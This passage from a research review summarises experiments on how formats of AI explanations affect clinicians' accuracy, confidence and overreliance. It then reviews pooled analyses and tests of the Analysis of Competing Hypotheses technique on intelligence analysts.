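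The clinicians were correct about 73% of the time without AI. A reasonably accurate AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The researchers also built deliberately biased AI models, such as one that gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. These models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and heatmaps did little to prevent the drop, even though they highlighted features irrelevant to pneumonia, such as bone density.

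Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that the team had chosen heatmaps with flaws it considered obvious, in which the AI focused entirely on irrelevant areas. But a heatmap shows only where the AI focused. To reject the diagnosis, a clinician has to understand what the colours mean, realise that the AI is inferring the patient's age from the bones, and conclude that its answer is unreliable. A sentence such as "I diagnosed pneumonia because the patient is over 80" would have made the flaw much plainer, though the experiment didn't test one.

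Heatmaps may add little even when the AI is sound. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not significant. The neurosurgeons went through the three conditions in sequence, so practice could have contributed to the rise.

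### Written explanations and heatmaps together

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared heatmaps with written explanations. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each X-ray, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was present. Each participant judged 20 images with no explanation, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The AI was right 70% of the time.

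When the AI was wrong, people with only a written explanation were less accurate than people with a heatmap (by 6.2 points) or with both (by 7.3 points). When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, they were more accurate than those with a heatmap (by 6.6 points) or with both (by 5.7 points). Across all the images, accuracy did not differ significantly between explanation types. People agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when they read its reasons and 63.8% on average in the other conditions. The written reasons seem to have shifted people's response bias, making them readier to accept whatever the AI suggested.

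Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, people who read a mostly accurate explanation were about 10 percentage points more likely to agree with it than people who saw no explanation. In one example, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs but gave an explanation that the radiologists rated highly. The AI can describe an X-ray correctly and still get the diagnosis wrong, so checking each statement may reassure the reader without revealing the error.

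Heatmaps and text worked best together when right answers came with good explanations and wrong answers came with poor ones. In those cases, people who saw both were 6.3 points more accurate than people with no explanation and 7.1 points more accurate than people with text alone. But a designer can't show only these cases without already knowing which answers are right. When wrong answers came with good explanations or right answers with poor ones, the combination appeared to lower accuracy by 3.9 points, though this result was just short of statistical significance.

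Written explanations led to the most overreliance, but the participants did not notice this. On average, they ranked written explanations first and heatmaps last, slightly below no explanation. A hospital that chose a format by asking its doctors would probably have picked written explanations.

Kayser and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Spitzer and colleagues' finding that longer explanations did not make radiologists follow more wrong advice, but the two studies made different comparisons. The plain answers in Spitzer and colleagues' study already contained some reasons, so adding more may have changed little. Their participants were also specialists, who were better able to see when a well-argued diagnosis didn't fit the scan.

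### Boxes and textbook examples

Researchers have also compared two kinds of visual explanation for an AI's reading of a chest X-ray. They asked 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, to read eight X-rays each. Some physicians saw a box around the area that supported the AI's diagnosis. Others saw a typical X-ray of a patient with that diagnosis, for comparison. The AI's advice was right in six of the eight cases.

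| | Box on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on the advice when the AI was right | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |

Boxes clearly helped physicians accept correct advice. With wrong advice, the two groups did not differ significantly, though each physician saw only two wrong diagnoses. Physicians with boxes also agreed with the AI faster, whether it was right or wrong. These figures give a d′ of about 0.4 with the example and 0.7 with the box, and a c of about 0.8 and 1.1 respectively. As with Tatasciore and colleagues' fuller display, sensitivity improved because people accepted more correct advice, not because they caught more errors.

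A box is quick to check because the physician only has to look inside it. That helps if the AI has found the right spot, but if the problem is elsewhere in the image, the box draws attention away from it. With an example image, the physician has to compare the whole X-ray, which takes longer and may leave more room for doubt.

### Layout in a medical chatbot

All these experiments changed both the content and the layout of the explanations. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to changing only the layout in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*. Their medical chatbot could explain a diagnosis as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text, without adding any diagnostic evidence. Twenty-two general practitioners each diagnosed 40 patients with lung conditions, using every format with both a more reliable and a less reliable version of the chatbot.

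| Format | Accuracy | Time with the reliable chatbot | Time with the unreliable chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 79 seconds | 107 seconds |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 99 seconds | 113 seconds |
| Table | 96.8% | 85 seconds | 91 seconds |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 87 seconds | 96 seconds |

The format had no significant effect on accuracy, but this is weak evidence that format doesn't matter. The doctors chose among only three diagnoses and were right more than 95% of the time even with the less reliable chatbot, so there was almost no room for improvement. They made only about 30 mistakes in the whole experiment, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

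When the chatbot was less reliable, doctors took 28 seconds longer with the decision tree but only six seconds longer with the table. This may be because a tree lets people move quickly through reasoning that makes sense and gives them specific branches to examine when it doesn't. The doctors also found the tree the least demanding format. But the extra time didn't measurably improve accuracy, so it could equally be a sign of confusion.

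Testing doctors on harder cases would show whether the tree helps them catch errors. Without that test, Chu and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about effort than about oversight. Flowcharts were the slowest and most demanding format with both versions of the chatbot, so they would need to clearly improve accuracy to be worth using.

### Advice before or after the clinician's own diagnosis

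Clinicians can see the AI's advice together with the case, or only after making their own diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on older diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming a first idea, but had little effect if they came later. This supports showing advice early, but the finding concerns average accuracy, which rises whenever people follow advice that is usually right. A physician who hasn't yet formed an opinion may also have less reason to doubt a wrong suggestion.

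In several recent experiments, clinicians gave their own judgment before seeing a machine's advice. In *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2023), 50 American physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman. They answered questions about risk and treatment, then read GPT-4's advice and could change their answers. This design shows how much the advice changes people's answers. Because no physician saw the advice first, the experiment can't show whether that order would have led to better answers.

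*Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports a larger test by Jiyoung Song and colleagues, published in August 2026. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest imaging cases with the help of a language model. In one case, three of five readers were wrong at first, but all five correctly diagnosed a fungal infection after seeing the model's output. In another, the model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, a type of cancer, with a rationale rated four out of five for quality, and four of the five readers accepted the diagnosis.

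Across the whole experiment, better rationales again reduced the odds of a reader rejecting a correct suggestion, by 21%, but raised the odds of accepting a wrong one by 71%. Making an initial diagnosis evidently doesn't fully protect readers from a persuasive mistake. It may offer some protection, but measuring it would require an experiment that compares diagnosing first with seeing the suggestion first on the same cases.

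In two of the experiments described above, doctors had access to the evidence before the AI's advice appeared but did not have to write down a diagnosis first. The physicians who saw boxes or examples had to open the X-ray, and Chu and colleagues' doctors had up to 90 seconds with the patient's file. Only about a quarter of the physicians reading X-rays gave the right answer when the advice was wrong, so looking at the evidence first was not enough to prevent errors.

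Committing to a diagnosis first has drawbacks. If the review ends whenever the doctor and the AI agree, as in Kokje and colleagues' experiment, nobody rechecks an error they share. A hospital could avoid this by showing the AI's evidence even when they agree. Song and colleagues warn that expertise can anchor people to their first judgment, so experts may also keep a wrong diagnosis when the AI is right.

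### Using what the expert knows

In Song and colleagues' experiment, more expert readers had 46% lower odds of accepting a wrong suggestion. But specialists seem to have had the same difficulty with the ranked list as everyone else. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in a radiologist's own specialty, steps raised accuracy by 13.0 points over no AI, while the list raised it by a non-significant 3.7. GPT-4's accuracy differed between the two formats, which complicates this comparison too.

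With most templates, experts use their knowledge only at the end, when they accept or reject the AI's conclusion. They could instead contribute it at the start. OC Academy, a medical education site, describes an experiment in which five experienced chest radiologists and five trainees interpreted 93 difficult cases. They first chose a diagnosis and described the main findings in their own words. The language model Gemini 3.0 Pro then analysed the descriptions, without seeing the images, and suggested possible interpretations.

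AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much* reports a study of brain scans by Severin Schramm and colleagues in which readers also gave the model descriptions. The model was more accurate with more experienced readers, but those readers gained less from its help. Experts gave it better information than novices did, but they often knew the answer already.

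In Song and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 was right in 76% of cases when it worked from radiologists' descriptions, and GPT-4o was right in 27% when it worked from the images. The difference can't be attributed entirely to the descriptions, because GPT-4o is an older model.

This arrangement has one advantage over steps or a ranked list for catching errors. An expert who has already written down what the scan shows can compare the model's reasons with those observations, and should notice if the diagnosis ignores one of them. The template could make this easier by listing each finding the expert reported and stating whether the proposed diagnosis explains it. In the case of the woman with the painful eye, a line for her years of blindness would have given the expert reason to question a diagnosis of carcinoma from elsewhere in the body, which does not explain the blindness well.

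This would not help with anything the expert failed to see. A model that works only from a written description can't point out a shadow on the lung that the description leaves out, and its well-reasoned answer could make the radiologist less likely to look again. A second model that reads the image independently could catch some of these omissions, if the radiologist sees its findings after writing the description.

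## Studies of reviewers' confidence, trust and attention

An explanation can make people surer of their decisions without changing those decisions, and a reviewer who feels sure may be less inclined to escalate a case. Several studies have measured both confidence and performance, but they use related terms for different things. Confidence can mean how sure people are of their own decision or how likely they think the machine is to be right. Trust is an attitude towards the machine, which people usually report in a questionnaire. Reliance is how far they follow its advice.

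### Length and stated certainty

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people in the United States to judge answers from three language models. Each person saw 40 questions and estimated the probability that the model's answer to each was right. For 179 of the participants, the researchers varied how long the explanation was and how certain it sounded. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The briefest version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

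Steyvers and colleagues found that people rated a model's answer as more likely to be right when it came with a short explanation than when it came alone, and more likely still when the explanation was long. But people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The study measured this as the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. People averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers, which is moderate evidence that length made no difference. The models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it.

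This is the clearest evidence that an explanation can raise confidence without improving judgment, but only the length and wording varied, while the layout stayed the same. Templates often add words because every field needs an entry, so a longer form may make readers more confident even if none of its fields helps them check the answer.

Stated certainty also had a strong effect, which could be useful. Steyvers and colleagues selected ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "not sure" for a doubtful answer. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because they knew too little to find a better answer. When they disagreed with the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right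 on 39% of the same questions. A reviewer who can escalate a doubtful case to an expert might gain more from such wording.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* also found that people became significantly more confident, but no more accurate, when they saw an explanation after the AI's answer. They were right 49.8% of the time with the answer alone and 48.8% with the explanation added. The test statistics imply only about 27 participants, and the figures average over several kinds of explanation, which could hide a helpful one. Explanations did help on the paper's law school entrance questions.

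### Persuasive explanations

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied how persuasive an explanation was. They asked 320 online participants to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases. One group saw only the prediction, while the others also saw an explanation in ordinary prose that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive. Participants made 20 decisions each and learned after each whether they had been right.

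Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people followed the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only its prediction (p = 0.03). The extremely persuasive text did not increase reliance further and may have put people off.

Relying more on an AI that is usually right should improve people's accuracy, unless they also accept enough more of its mistakes to cancel the gain. If the AI is right 70% of the time and people accept ten percentage points more of both its right and its wrong predictions, their accuracy rises by four points. Accuracy stays level only if acceptance of wrong predictions rises about 2.3 times as much as acceptance of right ones. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that acceptance rose at least as much for wrong predictions as for right ones, which helps explain why they detected no gain in accuracy.

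Marusich and colleagues found that explanations made no substantial difference to how much more confident people were when they were right than when they were wrong. This finding doesn't show whether explanations made people more confident on average.

### Clinicians who felt surer

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. They judged 65 images without the model's help, 65 with its estimate, and 65 with its estimate and an explanation. The explanation showed heatmaps and parts of earlier images that the model had identified as similar.

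| | Alone | With estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Agreement with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |

Adding the explanation raised confidence significantly (p = 0.014), but the changes in error and agreement could easily be due to chance. Ratings of the statement "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5, which could also be due to chance.

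The apparent rise in confidence without a gain in accuracy is partly a product of the statistics. Some of the reported p-values are too small to have come from ten pairs of scores, so the confidence tests seem to have treated hundreds of ratings from ten people as independent. The test for error compared the stages as if different people had taken part in each, which makes real changes harder to detect. Error fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which was more than the rise in confidence of about a tenth. Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, so practice could have made them more confident.

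Individual participants differed widely from the averages. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% after the explanations appeared, and another's fell from 97% to 69%. A template that works well on average could still make some reviewers perform worse.

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested software that underlines sentences in a child's medical notes, links them to the diagnostic criteria for autism and suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees judged two cases with the software and two without it. They were right 57% of the time with it and 67% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Their confidence, on a scale from 0 to 2, averaged 1.33 with the software and 1.09 without. The researchers call this rise significant in their discussion, but the p-value of 0.058 is just above the usual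 threshold of 0.05.

Most of the rise in confidence came from people still in training. Their confidence rose from 0.70 to 1.15, while their accuracy fell from 65% to 55%. Clinicians who had finished training were already confident and changed little.

Reviewers were about as confident when the software's suggestion was wrong (an average of 1.40) as when it was right (1.31), although only ten decisions involved a wrong suggestion. The experiment also varied the whole tool at once, so the underlining, the links to the criteria and the suggested diagnosis could each have contributed to the results.

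Doctors sometimes become less confident when a machine misleads them. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes an experiment in which 30 physicians read electrocardiograms. Wrong automated diagnoses cut the accuracy of heart specialists in training from about 85% to 42%, and that of the other physicians from 86% to 27%. Both groups reported lower confidence in these cases, so sending low-confidence decisions to a colleague might have caught some of the errors.

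### Where reviewers look

Reviewers divide their attention between an explanation and the material it explains. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 16 hospital staff, mostly ward managers, as they reviewed suggested changes to a shift schedule. Each person judged six suggestions that came with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six that came without one.

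| | No reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of looking time on the suggestions (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share of looking time on the schedule (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Suggestions accepted, out of six (average) | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence, out of seven (average) | 5.69 | 5.75 |

Showing reasons significantly shifted attention from the schedule to the suggestions, but did not significantly change acceptance or confidence. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the reasons made it less necessary to check the schedule by eye, but people may instead have checked less than they should have. The experiment can't show which, because it did not measure whether people accepted the right suggestions. Some shift was likely anyway because the reasons added text to read, though only a few words.

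Romeo and Conti describe a study of people selecting job candidates in which highly condensed charts reduced checking without lowering the quality of the decisions. Participants who knew that the AI could make mistakes checked more, but stressing participants' responsibility for the outcome made no significant difference.

Leroy and colleagues removed explicit diagnoses from the notes in their experiment but accidentally left in a sentence stating that one child had autism, which created a small test of attention. The software wrongly suggested that the child did not have autism. Two of the six people who saw this case with the software answered correctly, as did three of the six who saw it without. These numbers are far too small to attribute the difference to the software, but the errors show that reviewers can easily overlook or discount decisive evidence in a long record.

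### Preference and performance

Organisations often ask users which display they like, but the answers can be misleading, as they were for the written explanations in Kayser and colleagues' X-ray experiment. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study also preferred and trusted the conventional designs more than the forcing designs, even though the forcing designs had reduced overreliance. Trust ratings can also mislead, since workers in Park and colleagues' study trusted the system more when they had missed a flaw.

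A low opinion of an AI does not necessarily stop people from relying on its advice. Romeo and Conti describe radiologists who rated advice lower when it came from an AI than when it came from a person, but still relied on it.

People can also prefer one form of explanation, and benefit from it, without changing how often they agree with the AI. Many explanation tools produce a chart of how much each feature, such as age or income, pushed the AI towards its prediction. Marusich and colleagues describe work by David Martens and others that turned such charts into short stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the original explanation in 93% of cases. The stories also greatly improved their understanding of the model's reasoning, but did not affect whether they agreed with its decisions. The change of form therefore did more than make people feel better informed, though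 agreement alone does not show whether they caught more errors.

In the ultrasound study, participants who found the explanations helpful tended to become more accurate with them, and those who did not tended to become less accurate (r = −0.74 between helpfulness ratings and the change in error). Nicolson and colleagues did not find that age, experience or earlier opinions predicted who would benefit. With only ten participants the evidence is weak, but it suggests that asking reviewers about a format is more informative after they have used it.

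### What the pooled analyses found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into one estimate. The usual benchmark is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The same team later published an update on generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. Both papers report differences in performance as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations.

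| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 106 | 451 |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |
| Role of explanations | No significant effect | Larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002) |

The 2026 result on explanations compares people who have an AI with people who have none, so the gain includes the benefit of the AI's answer. Experiments with explanations may also have used more accurate AI systems or easier tasks, and the analysis did not correct for testing many such factors. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory and warn against reading them as cause and effect.

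In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and checked whether people were told the right answer after each case. When people received explanations but no such feedback, they and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When they received both, they did 0.30 standard deviations better, although that estimate is uncertain enough to include no benefit. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

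That is plausible, but none of the experiments varied feedback, and only 24 of the 172 results with explanations involved it. Marusich and colleagues gave everyone feedback after every decision, and explanations still did not improve accuracy. Feedback may be necessary for learning but not sufficient, especially when the explanation contains nothing people can check.

Reviews that describe studies without combining their effects reach mixed conclusions. Romeo and Conti examined 35 studies with 19,774 participants and concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often fail to improve accuracy or reduce overreliance. One of the reviewed studies offered people several explanation formats and found no significant improvement in detection of wrong advice. Another found that very simple explanations increased overreliance. The review deliberately selected work on overreliance,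 so its conclusions are probably more negative than those of a review of the whole literature would be.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reports more positive results. Of 140 studies, 53 dealt with explanations or with ways of showing uncertainty. Thirty-eight of these reported that explanations or confidence scores made the AI easier to interpret and diagnoses more accurate. In 22, which can overlap with the 38, the format mattered, and some styles added mental effort or encouraged overreliance. Counting studies this way gives a small, weak experiment as much weight as a large one.

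*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that trust or confidence rose in 24 of 33 assessments (73%) and that diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34 (68%). In one of the review's examples of better performance, the experiment with neurosurgeons, nearly all of the improvement came from the AI's prediction and not from the heatmap. The closeness of the two shares therefore does not necessarily contradict the claim that explanations only raise confidence.

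*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) pools 90 studies on the narrower question of whether people trust explainable systems more. Even a strong correlation would not show whether the trust was deserved.

### Why pooling cannot rank the formats

Averaging the results of studies that compare explanations with no explanation combines formats that may have opposite effects. If one template raised the detection rate by ten points and another lowered it by ten, explanations would appear to make no difference across an equal number of similar experiments on each, even though the choice of template would change the detection rate by twenty points.

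The most informative experiments on format may contribute nothing to a meta-analysis that records only whether an explanation was present. Zhou and colleagues gave every student an explanation, as did Nguyen and colleagues, so such an analysis would put all of their groups in the same category and ignore the differences between a diagram, highlights and plain text. To compare formats, a meta-analysis would need to record how each explanation was laid out and combine the differences between formats within each experiment.

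It would also need to record caught errors and false alarms separately, which overall accuracy scores don't do. The 2026 analysis also pools gains in speed and creative quality with its accuracy results.

### Does structure only raise confidence?

The claim is best supported for explanations that add text but nothing the reader can check, such as the longer answers in Steyvers and colleagues' study. The evidence from clinicians is weaker, because the rise in confidence was tiny in the ultrasound study and uncertain in the autism study.

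The way information is displayed can affect how many mistakes people find, as well as how confident they are. Diagrams helped students find more mistakes in mathematics solutions, and coloured highlights led other students to miss more. A display can also lower confidence. When Rollwagen and colleagues added shading to staffing forecasts to show uncertainty, confidence fell from 5.00 to 3.94 out of 7, while scores on questions about the forecasts barely changed. Many people misread the shading, so their lower confidence was not a sign of better understanding.

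Researchers have largely not tested whether layout alone makes people more confident. The experiments on confidence changed the length, wording or presence of an explanation, or the whole tool around it. None compared the same sentences laid out as a paragraph and as numbered steps while measuring both people's confidence and how many errors they caught.

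## Tests of structured techniques on intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies used fixed formats for reasoning long before AI systems produced explanations. Researchers have tested one of these formats, an evidence matrix called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), on working analysts. ACH made the analysts better at recognising which evidence was useful, but not at reaching the right conclusion.

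### Why agencies adopted the techniques

A structured analytic technique is a set procedure that makes analysts spell out their reasoning. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes the mistakes that agencies hoped these techniques would prevent. Analysts may look for evidence that confirms what they already believe (confirmation bias). They may settle on the first plausible explanation, cling to an early estimate, or assume that foreign leaders think like their own. In a group, people may keep quiet to preserve agreement.

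The techniques spread after the intelligence failures over Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. Some of the evidence came from an informant code-named Curveball, who made up claims about a biological weapons programme (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020, *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*). A 2004 US law required analysts to use structured techniques, according to Stephen Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*.

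One in three of the 80 analysts Coulthart surveyed at an American agency never used structured techniques. Analysts often told Artner and colleagues that the techniques take too long, but in Coulthart's survey, those under more time pressure were not significantly less likely to use them. Training and a belief in the techniques' value were more clearly linked to use.

Agencies adopted the techniques mainly because they seemed sensible. Richards Heuer, the CIA analyst who designed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), noted in 2009 that no part of the US intelligence community had the authority or resources to test them systematically. When Artner and colleagues interviewed managers and analysts in 2014, they found no agency that routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of its work. Agencies graded samples of their reports, but not on whether the conclusions proved right.

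### How ACH ranks explanations

Heuer wanted to stop analysts from fixing on one explanation and collecting evidence for it. His procedure has eight steps. In an invented example, a foreign power station has suddenly shut down, and an analyst wants to know why.

The analyst lists the possible explanations (step 1) and the relevant evidence (step 2), then rates how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation (step 3). Ratings run from −2 (highly inconsistent) through 0 (neutral) to +2 (highly consistent).

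| Evidence | Equipment failure | Planned maintenance | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steam is rising from the cooling towers | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| The operator gave no warning | +1 | −2 | +1 |
| Lorries delivered turbine parts the next day | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Hackers had published the station's passwords | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| **Inconsistency score** | **0** | **−2** | **−1** |

In step 4, the analyst removes evidence that doesn't help distinguish between the explanations, such as the missing steam, which fits all three equally well. In step 5, the analyst adds up the negative ratings in each column and ignores the positive ones. Equipment failure has no negative ratings, so it ranks first, followed by a cyberattack and then planned maintenance.

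In step 6, the analyst checks how much the ranking depends on a few ratings. If the lorries were only making a routine delivery, the turbine parts would no longer count against a cyberattack, and cyberattack would tie with equipment failure. In the last two steps, the analyst reports the conclusion and lists future events that would support or weaken it, such as similar shutdowns at stations with the same software.

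The rule of counting only negative ratings resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that observations can refute a universal claim but never prove it. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. But a single fact rarely refutes an explanation of a particular event, and supporting evidence can make one explanation much more likely than another. Under this rule, the published passwords don't affect the ranking in the power station case. If positive ratings also counted, a cyberattack would tie with equipment failure.

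Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, uses both kinds of evidence. For two explanations, A and B, it can be written as

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if A is true ÷ chance of the evidence if B is true)

Evidence that is equally likely under both explanations multiplies the odds by one, so it has no effect here either. But suppose that equipment failures are 50 times as common as cyberattacks, and that a password leak is five times as likely before a cyberattack as before a failure. The leak then cuts the odds in favour of equipment failure from 50:1 to 10:1. ACH gives the leak no weight and has no step for considering how common each explanation is.

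The ratings are also vague. Karvetski and Mandel point out that ACH never defines consistency. One analyst may rate how likely the evidence would be if the explanation were true, while another rates how likely the explanation is given the evidence. Small differences in ratings can change the result. An analyst who gave the missing warning −1 and the turbine parts −2 would rank planned maintenance above a cyberattack.

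### Fifty analysts and four tribes

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports an experiment on 50 British analysts with an average of 14 months in the job. The researchers randomly assigned half to take a half-day course in the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and then use the technique on a test case. The others worked as they liked and took the course afterwards.

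The case was about a captured man from an imaginary region with four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts knew 12 facts about him, such as which languages he spoke, and knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe. If the facts are treated as independent, Bayes' theorem gives a 46% chance that he belonged to the Conda, the second-largest tribe. The chances are 31% for the Dengo, 15% for the Bango and 8% for the Acanda.

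| | ACH | No prescribed technique |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Identified all 12 facts as relevant | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how informative each fact was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Checked how a changed assumption would affect the conclusion | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own scoring | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

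The ACH group was more thorough but no more accurate. Guessing would have produced about six right answers in a group of 25, so neither group did well. The experiment was too small to show whether ACH helps or hurts accuracy, since the results are consistent with anything from a loss of about 24 percentage points to a gain of about 29.

The task also exposed a known weakness of ACH. Someone who combined the 12 facts perfectly but ignored the population shares would have found the Acanda and the Conda about equally likely, although there were six times as many Conda. Dhami and colleagues acknowledge that ACH departs from Bayes' theorem when some hypotheses start out much more likely than others. The criticism is fair because real explanations also differ in how common they are. ACH might do better when the explanations are about equally common.

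Most of the ACH group didn't follow the technique fully. Only five of them counted just the evidence against each tribe, as the training required, while 19 combined evidence for and against. The experiment therefore shows how ACH works when people apply it imperfectly after a short course. In the other group, 14 of the 25 analysts drew a matrix with the tribes in columns and the facts in rows, although nobody had told them to. The experiment therefore compared a prescribed structure with whatever structure analysts chose for themselves.

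### Probabilities that add up to too much

After the task, the same 50 analysts estimated the probability that the man belonged to each tribe. The researchers reported these estimates in a separate paper in 2018, so the two papers describe one experiment and should not count as two independent failures of ACH.

| | ACH | No prescribed technique |
|---|---|---|
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
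| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Correlation with the correct ranking of the tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the facts | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The four probabilities should have added up to 100%. The ACH group's total exceeded that by more than the other group's, and its errors were larger, but chance could explain both differences. When analysts instead judged whether the man came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their two probabilities added up to almost exactly 100%. Splitting the possibilities further pushed the total above 100%, much as splitting a branch of a fault tree makes people give it more weight.

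ACH's clearest benefit, in the last row, was that its users judged the usefulness of each fact far better than the other group did, a difference much too large to be due to chance. They may have learned this from rating each fact against all four tribes before moving on to the next. But the ACH users who judged the facts best were no more accurate about the tribes. ACH seems to have helped its users decide which facts to look at without giving them a good way to combine those facts.

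The researchers also tried correcting the probabilities after the analysts had finished. The simplest correction divides each probability by the total. If an analyst gives the tribes 60%, 40%, 50% and 50%, which add up to 200%, the corrected figures are 30%, 20%, 25% and 25%. This correction reduced the average error from 23 points to 13. A more complex correction reduced it to 15 points, and averaging those corrected answers across all 50 analysts reduced it to 9. Most of the benefit of averaging came from combining just three people.

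These gains are less impressive than they look. Giving every tribe 25% would have produced an average error of 13.5 points, and repeating the population shares would have reduced that to 9.5. Correction mostly removed the analysts' exaggeration, and averaging reduced the error in random answers about as much as it did in the analysts' estimates. However, averaging also improved the analysts' ranking of the tribes, which it did not do for random answers, so their estimates contained some useful information.

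### Other tests of ACH

The tribes task gave analysts exact and reliable figures, which real informants rarely provide. Karvetski and Mandel used less certain evidence in an experiment with 227 Canadian graduates, who were not analysts. Each participant judged whether six graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists, using a background check and claims from two informants. One informant might be "completely reliable" and another of unknown reliability. Some participants used ACH for every suspect, and the others used no technique.

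The cases had no correct answers, so Karvetski and Mandel measured whether people's judgments were consistent. They first asked people what probability each description of reliability implied, then used Bayes' theorem to calculate what each person should have concluded. ACH brought people no closer to those conclusions. The six cases also formed three mirror-image pairs, in which the same kinds of evidence supported opposite conclusions. People's judgments of the two cases in a pair should have mirrored each other, but they missed by an average of 22 points with ACH and 18 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance.

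ACH also did not stop people from giving weight to uninformative evidence. A claim that is as likely to be false as true should count equally for both hypotheses. Karvetski and Mandel estimate that ACH users gave such claims about a third of the weight they gave to completely reliable ones. People seem to have responded to what the informant claimed even when they had no reason to believe it.

Karvetski and Mandel describe another experiment, in which ACH users tended to treat two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as independent. They did so even more when the duplication was easier to see. A machine's explanation that repeated one fact on several lines of a matrix could mislead readers in the same way.

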